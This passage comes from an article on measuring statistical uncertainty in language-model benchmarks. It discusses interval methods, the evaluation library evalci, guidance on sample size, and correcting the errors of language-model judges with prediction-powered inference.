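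Rankings on the new tasks are less certain, partly because a language model plays the customer. In the airline domain, with Gemini-3-Flash as the customer, GPT-5.2 scored 49% as the agent and Gemini-3-Flash scored 34%. With GPT-5.2 as the customer, Gemini-3-Flash led by 56% to 34%. By Wang's rule of thumb, each lead has a standard error of about 7 points, so the 37-point change in the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. An interval computed with only one simulated customer would not reflect the uncertainty from the choice of customer model.

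### What the software computes

Researchers often use whatever their software provides. According to Arawjo, two common industry tools, Weights & Biases Weave and promptfoo, give no measure of uncertainty. LLM Comparator displays 95% intervals with no description of how it computes them. ChainForge, an earlier tool by Arawjo and colleagues, draws bar charts without error bars.

Chandrahas (2026) presents a much more complete Python library in *evalci*. It reads results from two widely used evaluation programs, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM. It offers Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals for pass/fail scores, and percentile and BCa bootstrap intervals for other scores. Its ordinary intervals assume independent items, so a user whose items share a source, or who has several attempts at each item, must call a separate function that resamples whole clusters.

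The Wilson interval is a good choice, but the bootstrap intervals for fractional scores are likely to be too narrow in small samples. The library's own checks would not easily reveal this. Their coverage test uses 200 simulated samples, so the measured coverage has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and a method with 92% coverage could look acceptable.

To compare two models, *evalci* reports a bootstrap interval and a p-value from a separate test. In small samples the two can disagree, as they would for the eight paired tasks discussed earlier. When they do, users should trust the p-value.

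Chandrahas demonstrates the library on published scores for nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After a correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant. Only average scores were available, so the analysis had to treat the models' results as independent. Chandrahas acknowledges that a paired analysis could make more of the gaps significant. By Wang's rule of thumb, pairing would put all three gaps more than three standard errors from zero, and they would probably be significant even after the correction.

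### What guidance asks for

Arawjo reports that proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for confidence intervals and for steps to reduce errors by language-model judges. These proposals do not recommend methods for small samples. Guidelines for software engineers call for "appropriate inferential statistics" and list the bootstrap as an option. An evaluator could satisfy a general request for intervals with a bootstrap over three tasks, as in the Sports domain of *LongDS-Bench*.

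According to Arawjo's summary, Keller and colleagues analyse only pass/fail data and note that very small benchmarks limit the usefulness of any frequentist method, including t and the bootstrap. Their analysis does not cover fractional or rubric scores.

The checklist by Bean and colleagues asks benchmark authors to report uncertainty for all main scores and to justify their sample size. Justifying the sample size would often be more useful than advice on which interval to use. With 45 questions and pass rates near 25%, a paired comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 18 points or more. Doing this calculation beforehand would have shown that the GPQA test was too small to confirm a gain of seven points.

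Dealing with judges' errors is important because a larger sample does not remove them. Arawjo warns against running statistical tests directly on a judge's scores, even when the judge agrees well with people. For several measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was almost perfect. One plausible reason is that a very consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias can look statistically significant.

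One correction, called prediction-powered inference, uses a small set of answers that people have also scored. In its simplest form, the corrected average is

(judge's average over all answers) + (average of human score minus judge's score on the checked answers).

The interval then has to include the uncertainty of both terms. In *LongDS-Bench*, for example, the judge agreed with people on 93.1% of the answers they checked. If all the disagreements shifted scores in the same direction, the average would be wrong by 6.9 points, about as much as the margin of error from having only 68 tasks. If half raised scores and half lowered them, the average would be unaffected.
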